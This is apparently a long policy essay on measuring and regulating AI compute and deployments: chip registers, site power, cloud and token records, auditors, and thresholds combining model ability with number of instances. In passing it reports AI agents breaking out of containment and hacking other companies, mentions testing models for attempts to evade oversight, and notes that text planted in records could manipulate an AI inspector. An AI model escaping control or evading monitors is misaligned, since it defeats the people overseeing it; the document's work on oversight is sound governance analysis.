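| Chip register | Who bought which chips | Total computing capacity | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Cluster report | A cluster's location and peak speed | How many copies could run there | Whether any do |
| Site power | Buildings, cooling equipment, sometimes electricity use | Number and type of chips | Models and users |
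| Cloud provider's records | Customer, type of chip, hours rented | Operations performed, and whether for training or inference | Which model ran, and the customer's own users |
| Token meters | Tokens per request and per account | Operations, if the model's size is known | Number of instances, and any unmetered use |
| Developer's reports | Figures the company has to publish or chooses to | Whether they are complete and comparable | Whatever the company left out |
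| Auditors inside the company | Internal records and staff | Why research has sped up | Records the company withholds |

### Registers of chips and clusters

A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and possibly where it is. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed that chipmakers keep track of their customers and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, use this information to maintain a register. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register with a chain of custody (a record of every transfer) to help stop dangerous training runs. Developers train and run models on the same kinds of chips, so the register would cover inference capacity too.

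The owner of a chip is often not its user. For example, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. A regulator adding up Anthropic's capacity from a register of owners would miss Colossus 1.

The US government once planned to collect reports on large computing clusters. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, built or owned one to report its location and total computing power. The interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. This threshold applied to the capacity of the hardware, whatever model ran on it, while the order's separate threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied to the training of a particular model.

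The reporting level equals about 100,000 H100s, the hardware that runs the million instances in the earlier example. The owner of Deployment B would therefore have had to report it even if its model had taken little compute to train.

The rule's conditions suited training better than inference. During pre-training, chips constantly exchange results, so developers want them close together with fast connections. Separate instances don't need to be linked this way, so their owner could spread a million of them over ten sites with 10,000 H100s each without having to report anything.

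The fixed reporting level also became outdated quickly. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, less than a year after the order. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, and at least five sites are now at more than seven times the reporting level.

The government gathered some information privately from AI developers in 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make reporting permanent. It never finalised the rule, as the Institute for Progress notes, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

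### What a site's power reveals

A large data centre is hard to hide. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI explains how it estimates a site's IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware. If it knows which chips a site has, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise, it may estimate from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable.

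The largest site in Epoch AI's database is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and the peak speed of about 1.475 million H100s. A ceiling on the number of copies follows from the formula used earlier:

**most copies = site power × peak operations per second per megawatt × utilisation ÷ operations per second per copy**

Colossus 2 has a peak of about 1.18 × 10¹⁸ operations per second per megawatt. Suppose it runs the model from the earlier example, which needs 10¹³ operations per second per copy. The site could run about 44 million copies at 30% utilisation, the top of the range considered earlier, and about 15 million at 10%.

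Memory could lower the ceiling further. If the site had 80 gigabytes of fast memory per H100 equivalent and each copy of the model needed 20, the site could hold fewer than six million copies. A smaller model would raise that limit.

The power figure is uncertain. Epoch AI reports that its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That error alone would put the ceiling of 44 million anywhere between about 32 million and 62 million. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November also gave Colossus 2 946 megawatts, about a quarter less than the database does.

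Not knowing the type of chip can cause a larger error:

| Site | IT power | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 | 269 |

A megawatt in Abilene supports more than four times as much computing as a megawatt in Wuhu. An estimate of a site's computing can therefore change much more than the estimate of its power. On 6 November, Epoch AI revised its list of the chips in Wuhu and cut the site's estimated computing from 97,000 H100 equivalents to 53,000, but its power estimate fell by only 1% (*AI data centers updates*, 2026).

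Even if a regulator knew the exact ceiling, it would not know actual use. Large AI data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity, and companies can divide one site among many jobs and users. If Colossus 2 drew 70% of its capacity, it could be running about ten million copies at 10% utilisation, or it could be using all its chips to train a new model and running no copies.

### Cloud providers' records

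Many AI developers rent their computing from cloud providers, which already keep records of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use these providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would help secure AI models, keep records, check what their customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

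Cloud providers hold data that could help. Their billing records show what hardware each customer rented and for how long, and customers can hardly falsify these records. Providers also monitor power and network traffic to keep their clusters running, and some monitor how busy each chip and its memory are. They normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

A cloud provider knows exactly how many chip-hours a customer rented, so it can estimate how much computing the customer did. A customer who rents 100,000 H100s for a day, for example, gets at most 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a tenth of that at 10% utilisation. Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation, and data on how busy the chips were would reduce it.

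Heim and colleagues consider this kind of accounting feasible, but conclude that providers cannot currently verify which model a customer is running without seeing the customer's code or data. The same reported amount of inference compute could be running a million copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters or ten million copies of a model one-tenth the size. Confidential computing, which uses secure hardware to confirm which code is running without revealing it, might eventually make this verification possible.

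Records of computing are more useful if the regulator knows who the customer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government require cloud providers to identify customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme would apply above a level of compute that the government adjusts over time to cover advanced AI development without burdening everyone else. Executive Order 14110 required extra record-keeping and reporting for foreign customers, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. Heim and colleagues would extend such checks to domestic customers, because dangerous development can also happen in the United States.

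Customer identification works better for training than for inference. Few customers can afford a huge training run, and each run lasts weeks. Inference consists of vast numbers of small requests, many sent by programs. The cloud provider's customer may also be an AI developer with millions of customers that the provider can't identify. Heim and colleagues do not count companies that only sell access to ready-made models as compute providers, so developers would need a separate duty to identify those users.

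Some cloud providers would also struggle to act as independent record-keepers. Google develops AI and rents out computing, and several other providers have close partnerships with AI developers. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's own data centres, so that it cannot escape them by claiming to have no customer. But the company would then keep records on itself, and a regulator would have to audit those records.

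### Token meters and other tools for inference

Token meters measure actual use more directly than any of these sources. When a program sends a request to a model through Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon, the response includes a count of the tokens read and written. The providers also count cached tokens and tokens used for reasoning.

In September 2026, Samar Ansari's *Beyond Training* rated token accounting and 19 other mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Ansari based the ratings on research papers and on documentation from the same four companies, mostly as it stood in May:

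| Rating | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Token accounting, account identification, limits on requests per customer |
| Near-term (2–3 years) | 2 | Secure hardware that vouches for the model it runs |
| Requires research (5–10 years) | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an output |
| Speculative | 1 | Monitoring the power used by each request |

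A mechanism counts as currently deployable if a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, even if it still needs a lot of work before a regulator could rely on it. Token accounting qualifies easily because all four companies meter tokens on a large scale to bill their customers.

Power monitoring got the lowest rating because none of the companies reports the energy used by each request, and Ansari found little research on using such figures for governance. Data centres already have power meters, and chips can report their own power use. Ansari thinks EU rules on energy reporting could push companies to develop power monitoring further, which might raise the rating to near-term within two years. The low rating does not apply to metering a whole building, which is much simpler.

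The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven mechanisms are too few for either figure to be precise.

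Ansari also assessed each mechanism against different opponents. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with few resources, but none was adequate against a state that runs models itself. Three offered partial protection against such a state: secure hardware, signed records of the tools a model uses, and limits on requests. The other seventeen were inadequate. Other companies' meters and filters have no effect on models that a state runs on its own servers.

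Ansari also did not rate token accounting adequate against a dishonest company that runs the model, even one with few resources. Such a company produces the token counts that the regulator would rely on. Token accounting is therefore ready for companies that report honestly, but a regulator that suspects a company of hiding instances would need other evidence.

Even accurate usage records would give a regulator an incomplete picture. A day's total of a trillion tokens could come from about 230,000 agents writing without a break, or from a billion chat replies of 1,000 tokens each. Location logs record the region that handled a request but do not prove which chips processed it. Detailed records also expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and eligible customers can arrange for it to keep none, so a regulator investigating an incident two months later might find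 little beyond billing totals.

### Telling different kinds of work apart

Outsiders have a reasonable chance of telling pre-training from inference if operators don't disguise their workloads. In pre-training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together and network traffic between them is heavy. Inference usually draws less power and draws it more evenly. The Institute for Progress cites early evidence that sorting undisguised workloads this way may be trivial.

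Disguised activity remains an unsolved problem, since an operator could make training draw power like inference or tamper with the meter. Heim and colleagues expect that customers who altered their workloads to escape detection would probably lose performance, so hiding a large training run could be expensive. Tamper-evident enclosures could protect the meters.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference even when nobody is disguising the workload. Much of it is inference, so a power meter might correctly detect inference in a building where every operation contributes to training.

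Research use and customer use are harder to separate. An agent performs the same kinds of operations on the same chips whether it is fixing code for a bank or for the developer's next model. To tell the two uses apart, a regulator needs to know who sent the request and why, which usually means looking at the developer's logs.

A regulator with records from both the cloud provider and the developer could compare them. Suppose the provider estimates that a developer's chips performed 10²⁵ operations of inference in a day, while the developer's token meters show that serving customers took 8 × 10²⁴. The remaining 2 × 10²⁴ would be enough to run 2.3 million instances of the example model inside the company. But if the provider overestimated utilisation by 25%, there would be no gap. The comparison could expose a large hidden fleet, but at such a busy company it could not expose one the size of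 Deployment B.

### What companies have to report

Current US laws give regulators little of the information they need to measure total AI activity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used internally, but these frameworks describe how a company manages risk rather than how much AI it runs. According to the Institute for Progress, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated AI research, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

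Bills before Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. It would also require them to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require companies to report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. This condition depends on what a model has shown it can do, so a company could run a hundred times as many copies without having to report again under it. As the Institute for Progress describes them, neither bill requires companies to report how many agents they run or how much inference compute their research uses.

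The institute wants companies to publish how they divide compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, other research and customer use. It also wants to know how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how often people review the tasks they delegate to AI. With those figures, outsiders could follow the shift from human to AI research much more closely.

However, the institute recommends against making this disclosure compulsory. It would limit legal requirements for public disclosure to information about risk management, and rely on employees and industry bodies to persuade companies to share the rest. That would avoid new regulation, but companies could keep choosing which figures to release and stop releasing them when they become awkward.

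### Auditors and automated inspectors

An auditor inside a company can compare its public figures with its internal records and ask staff what the agents are doing. The Institute for Progress proposes placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, inside leading AI companies to learn about major research projects and internal use of AI. The centre would need at least $84 million a year for this and its other work.

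When METR worked with Anthropic, the company decided how much evidence the public could see. Government staff might avoid this problem, depending on their legal powers. Staff whom the company can ask to leave are in a weaker position than inspectors with a right to the records.

Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of a data centre's work and check that the results match the company's claims. The threat of a check may deter cheating even if most work goes unexamined, as with tax audits. Another proposal is to let a trusted AI system inspect confidential records, give a minimal answer such as "no breach", and then erase its memory. The company might plant text in the records to manipulate this inspector, so the institute expects any reliable system to compare several methods. None of these methods is mature, and by one optimistic estimate, barely 50 people in the world work on the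 technology for verifying how others use their chips.

### Activity outside the records

Internal use may be the largest gap in what a regulator can observe. Leading AI companies now use more computing to develop new models than to serve customers, according to the Institute for Progress. If a company uses its own models for research in its own data centres, there are no customer bills or separate cloud provider records of that use. A regulator could still estimate the data centres' capacity, but would depend on reports, audits or whistleblowers to learn how the company uses it.

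Anyone can download an open-weight model and run copies whose use the developer can't measure. If they rent chips, the cloud provider can still record the hours, but no outside company has a record if they use their own hardware. Some networks split a single request among computers in different places, so no participant handles all of the work. *Beyond Training* concludes that for models running on people's own machines, governments would have to fall back on controlling the hardware.

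Several small sites can together host a large fleet. Epoch AI generally tracks US data centres that will have at least 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. A 50-megawatt site with the same computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 would have about 59,000 H100 equivalents. At 10% utilisation, it could run about 590,000 copies of the example model. Two such sites could therefore host all of Deployment B, although each would be too small for Epoch AI to usually track and too small to fall under the revoked US cluster rule.

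Foreign hosting adds a legal problem to the technical one. A user in one country may send a request to a company based in another, which processes it in a third. The Institute for Progress reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. Intelligence agencies could look for undeclared sites by using satellites and tracking chip sales, but those methods are better at revealing how much computing capacity a site has than how it is used.

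### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring individual requests to an AI model raises much greater privacy concerns than monitoring a training run. Ansari compares request monitoring to communications surveillance and considers it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement.

Heim and colleagues reply that regulators can learn a lot from billing and hardware data without seeing what customers ask or what the model answers. This answers the objection well for an input-based aggregate threshold, because a regulator can learn that a company's agents wrote four trillion tokens yesterday without reading any of them. The reply is weaker if the threshold covers only certain work, such as AI research, because someone then has to find out what the agents were doing. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that even hardware data can reveal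 some details of a customer's work if it is fine-grained enough.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. For example, how a company splits its computing between pre-training and reinforcement learning could reveal where it expects its next improvements. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions.

The Institute for Progress replies that the leading companies in the US and China probably already understand most of the general technical facts. For figures on a single company's use of AI in research, it argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity, except for some new breakthroughs. The first point is plausible for industry-wide trends, but a rival might still learn something from one company's breakdown.

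Confidential reports to a government would keep the figures from competitors, but outsiders could not check them. A company could instead publish only its total inference compute, which would reveal less about its methods than a breakdown. But that total includes customers' chats as well as the company's own research agents, so it would be of limited use for a threshold on automated research.

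## Can one rule combine both kinds of threshold?

A rule can combine a per-instance threshold with an aggregate one in four main ways. It can require stronger safeguards when a deployment meets either threshold, or only when it meets both. It can limit how many instances the developer may run based on a test of the model's ability. Or it can set a threshold for a score that multiplies ability by scale.

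For autonomy risks, the rule that works best limits how many instances a developer can run based on what one instance can do, because the developer can test a model before running it widely. But this rule needs a separate check on very large numbers of weaker models running together.

### Four designs applied to three deployments

Deployment A has 100 instances of a model that can finish 40-hour tasks, and Deployment B has a million instances of a model that can finish one-hour tasks. Suppose there is also a Deployment C, with 90,000 instances of a model that can finish 30-hour tasks.

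In this example, the per-instance threshold is 40 hours and the aggregate threshold is 100,000 instances. Under the rule that limits scale by ability, a developer that has not yet shown its safeguards to be adequate may run ten million instances of a model that can finish only tasks of under eight hours. The limit falls to 10,000 instances if the model can finish eight-hour tasks but not 40-hour tasks, and to ten if it can finish 40-hour tasks. The score is the number of instances times the task length in hours, and its threshold is 500,000.

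| Design | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either threshold suffices | Safeguards | Safeguards | None |
| Both thresholds required | None | None | None |
| Ability limits scale | Safeguards (100 instances, limit 10) | None (1 million, limit 10 million) | Safeguards (90,000, limit 10,000) |
| Product score | None (4,000) | Safeguards (1 million) | Safeguards (2.7 million) |

These results depend on the numbers chosen. For example, raising the strictest limit from ten instances to 1,000 would exempt A. But each design has weaknesses that better numbers would not remove.

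If crossing either threshold triggers the rule, a developer can't avoid it by keeping only one quantity low. The rule still misses deployments like C that are just below both thresholds. It also applies needlessly to a single copy of a capable model in a sealed laboratory, and to a million copies that summarise meetings. The EU AI Act partly follows this design, since the Commission can designate a model that is below the compute threshold.

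*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly moves a system towards a higher tier if it can start sub-agents or acquire resources, even if its capability scores alone would put it lower. The paper's argument is that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any malfunction. That argument would support a product score at least as well as it supports moving the system up a tier.

Requiring both thresholds to be met causes the fewest false alarms, although it would still flag a large fleet of capable models doing harmless customer service. It misses A and B, and it would let a developer keep a very capable model under weak security as long as few copies were running. California's heaviest duties apply only when both kinds of threshold are met, with training compute as a proxy for ability and yearly revenue as a proxy for scale.

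If a model's measured ability determines how many copies may run, a wrong test result leads to a wrong limit. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, covers all three bands in the example, so the developer would not know whether it was allowed to run ten million copies, 10,000 or ten. A cautious rule would use the upper end of the range but would restrict some models needlessly. This design also doesn't address harm that a few instances within the limit can cause.

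A product score catches C, but it allows a high value of one factor to make up for a low value of the other. That is reasonable only if many weak instances can really replace a few strong ones. The exchange rate can be made explicit by giving task length a weight, *w*:

**score = instances × (task length in hours)ʷ**

With *w* = 1, B scores 250 times as high as A. They score the same when *w* is about 2.5, and with *w* = 3, A scores more than six times as high as B. Nobody has measured the right weight, and it presumably depends on how easily the work can be split.

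Multiplying by the number of instances is also questionable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that counting copies is an inadequate measure of effective capability. Multiplying can overstate how much work the copies do, because their outputs may not be independent, and understate the damage from a flaw they share.

### Effective Compute-at-Risk

The international banking rules known as Basel III require banks to hold capital against their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a comparable score for models that AI companies use internally, called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

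**ECAR = C × A × R**

*C* is the model's effective training compute. *A* is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most agentic system in the industry so far. *R* is its reach, also on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the share of other systems and users the model could affect if it were misaligned, relative to the most widely deployed model. A higher score brings stricter controls.

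Mehta's example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and used by about 400 of a company's researchers. It has many tools but can't deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15 because, although only employees use it, it writes code that feeds into production systems. The score is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below an illustrative top tier that starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

However, the company has disclosed only part of the agent's access to tools, so the true values could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which give a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the top tier. Together with poor results on testing and robustness, this means the company must isolate the agent's network, stop it writing to the production pipeline until an independent audit, and add no users or tools. Using the upper values gives companies a reason to disclose more.

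Multiplication causes a problem when a model is completely sealed off, because its reach, and therefore its score, is close to zero however capable it is. But its developer could connect it to other systems within a day, or it could break out, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Mehta therefore wants the regulator to recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes, and to apply a small minimum value of *R* to any model above a capability threshold.

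Mehta doesn't specify this minimum. If it were 0.01, a fully autonomous model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would score 3 × 10²⁴, only 6% of the score needed for the top tier. The model would reach that tier only if the minimum were at least about 0.17, which is no longer small. A separate part of the proposal would do more to address models like A's. It lets the regulator tighten controls immediately if a model crosses a set threshold in a dangerous-capability test, whatever the model's score.

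ECAR would not reliably detect deployments like B. Reach measures how many systems and users a model could affect, and a million instances working on one closed research project might affect few of either. Also, since neither *A* nor *R* can exceed 1, the score cannot exceed the model's training compute. If B's model took 10²⁵ operations to train, it could not reach the top tier even with a billion copies. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing compute-threshold regime attaches duties to inference, and ECAR leaves much the same gap.

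Another gap is that the scales are relative, so if every company doubled the reach of its models, each model's *R* would stay the same. A deployment does not become safer because its competitors have grown, though Mehta considers it an advantage that the scales move with the industry. The tiers and factor values are illustrative, and Mehta proposes calibrating them in a pilot.

### Expected harm

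The formula that Anterola and colleagues use for misuse is also a product:

**expected yearly harm = N × P × h**

Volume enters through *N*, the number of attempts per year, and the model's ability mainly through *P*, the probability of success. The harm from each success is *h*. Two of their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, assuming anyone could use it through a public interface, show how the factors trade off:

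| Crime | Extra attempts (N) | Success rate (P) | Harm per success (h) | Extra yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing login details by phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large organisations | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

The more common, less sophisticated crime does more damage in total, although each successful attack does far less. Across ten kinds of attack, it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the extra harm of about $68 billion a year. But Anterola and colleagues chose these inputs to illustrate the method, and they acknowledge that the large share from common crime is a modelling choice, not a finding. The 60% figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which the model completed in six of ten runs.

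Their proposed trigger for cyberattacks is a per-instance test that does not depend on these dollar figures. It requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole 32-step simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. Once a model meets this threshold, the harm formula indicates how much to restrict access. To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

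The formula treats volume and ability as separate, but Anterola and colleagues warn that this may fail when AI carries out attacks by itself. The number of attempts could then depend on what the model can do rather than on how many criminals there are. If a new model doubled the success rate and let each attacker make 100 times as many attempts, expected harm would rise 200-fold, but a test of one instance would show only the doubling.

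Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to misuse but not to automated AI research. A cyberattack has a recognisable attempt, a victim and a loss, and it can be compared to past incidents. Automated research has no single path to harm. It could worsen many other risks by speeding up AI progress or making new models harder to understand, and it has no historical precedent from which to estimate *N*, *P* or *h*. They use the observed rate of AI progress instead. Even for biological weapons, where the formula fits better, they find too little evidence to set a numerical threshold, and a key gap is the lack of expert estimates of how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack.

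Their adjustment for release conditions would also be misleading for autonomy risks. It treats internal use as the safest condition because few potential criminals have access. But a company's largest fleet of research agents may run entirely inside the company, where automated research and loss of control are most likely to begin.

### Moving resources out of risky research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version, in which the government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other uses, such as serving customers, building new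 applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences.

The institute lists possible thresholds only as illustrations. They include a set pace of capability improvement, an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and a series of misalignment incidents that together cause a certain amount of harm. A single instance might meet the encryption threshold. The proposal could therefore use per-instance thresholds, aggregate ones or both.

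It would not work well with a limit on all of a company's instances, because moving chips from research to customers need not reduce the number of copies, and would increase it if the chips had been training new models. The limit would have to cover only the specified research, but outsiders find it hard to tell research from customer use. Customers could also use their copies for AI research.

The institute does not argue that current automation justifies such a step, and crossing a threshold would lead only to considering it. Fist, Khan and other members of the institute's team write in their summary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments implement it badly. They want governments to prepare now with measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research proves less dangerous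 than feared.

Evidence from November strengthens the case for preparing. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. Zvi highlights METR's conclusion that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Companies and governments would probably find it easier to agree on thresholds before any company has clearly crossed them.

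Delaying a model's public release would not have the same effect as moving resources. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that such a delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities.

According to the same article, restrictions on compute or automated research would reduce US companies' lead over China, but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so losing a large share of compute sets a company back less than one might expect. For instance, if a company's training compute normally grows 4.2-fold a year, halving it sets the company back about six months. Moving resources therefore sacrifices less progress, but a modest shift would do little to slow a dangerous acceleration.

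### When to test and when to count

A developer can test a model's ability before release, and the result remains useful until someone changes the model, its tools or its budget. But the number of instances can change at any time, especially when a training run ends and frees its chips.

Even ordinary growth can be fast. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October 2026, while use at the 90th percentile rose 105%. If those rates continued, use would grow more than fourfold at the median and almost ninefold at the 90th percentile between quarterly reviews. One month is too short to establish a trend, and spending doesn't measure the number of instances, but even a quarterly review could clearly come too late.

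A rule can allow for steady growth by requiring a report well before the limit:

**reporting level = limit ÷ (monthly growth factor)ᵐ**

Here *m* is the number of months a review takes. With a limit of 100,000 instances, growth of 62% a month and a two-month review, the developer would have to report at about 38,000 instances. Reporting early does not protect against a sudden jump. To prevent a jump past the limit, the developer's own software would have to block new instances once the limit is reached, and a regulator would need continuing access to the logs to check that the block was working.

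OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before public release. At each review, it considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This resembles a rule that limits a model's scale according to its ability, but OpenAI sets no numerical limit. The reviews alone would not catch growth in internal use from 1,000 agents to a million, because the model would stay in the same stage. OpenAI's monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools could reveal that growth, but someone would need to have the duty to act on it.

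Limits on the number of instances stop working once a model's weights are published or stolen. The decision to release a model, and the security of its weights, should therefore depend on the largest number of instances that others could afford to run, not on the number the developer is running.

### The verdict on A and B

Deployment A should have stronger safeguards now, although it does the work of only 50 people. Its model can already complete a week of work unaided, and the only thing keeping the deployment small could change within days. The owner should protect the weights against theft, test the model for attempts to evade oversight, and stay within an approved number of instances until both are done.

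Deployment B should trigger an investigation and close monitoring, but not automatically the same safeguards as A. Its instances may be answering a million unrelated questions, in which case stronger protection of the weights would achieve little. If the instances are working together on AI research that splits into checkable pieces, or have access to the systems that train new models, B should have the same safeguards as A. The monitoring should start before anyone knows which case applies, because even very rare behaviour is likely to appear among a million instances.

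A practical rule would therefore use two triggers with different consequences. A model's ability would determine the security it requires and the number of instances allowed, while a very large fleet would prompt an investigation whatever the model's test score. An investigation is much less disruptive than halting a deployment, so regulators could set the second trigger well below 100,000 instances and accept more false alarms.
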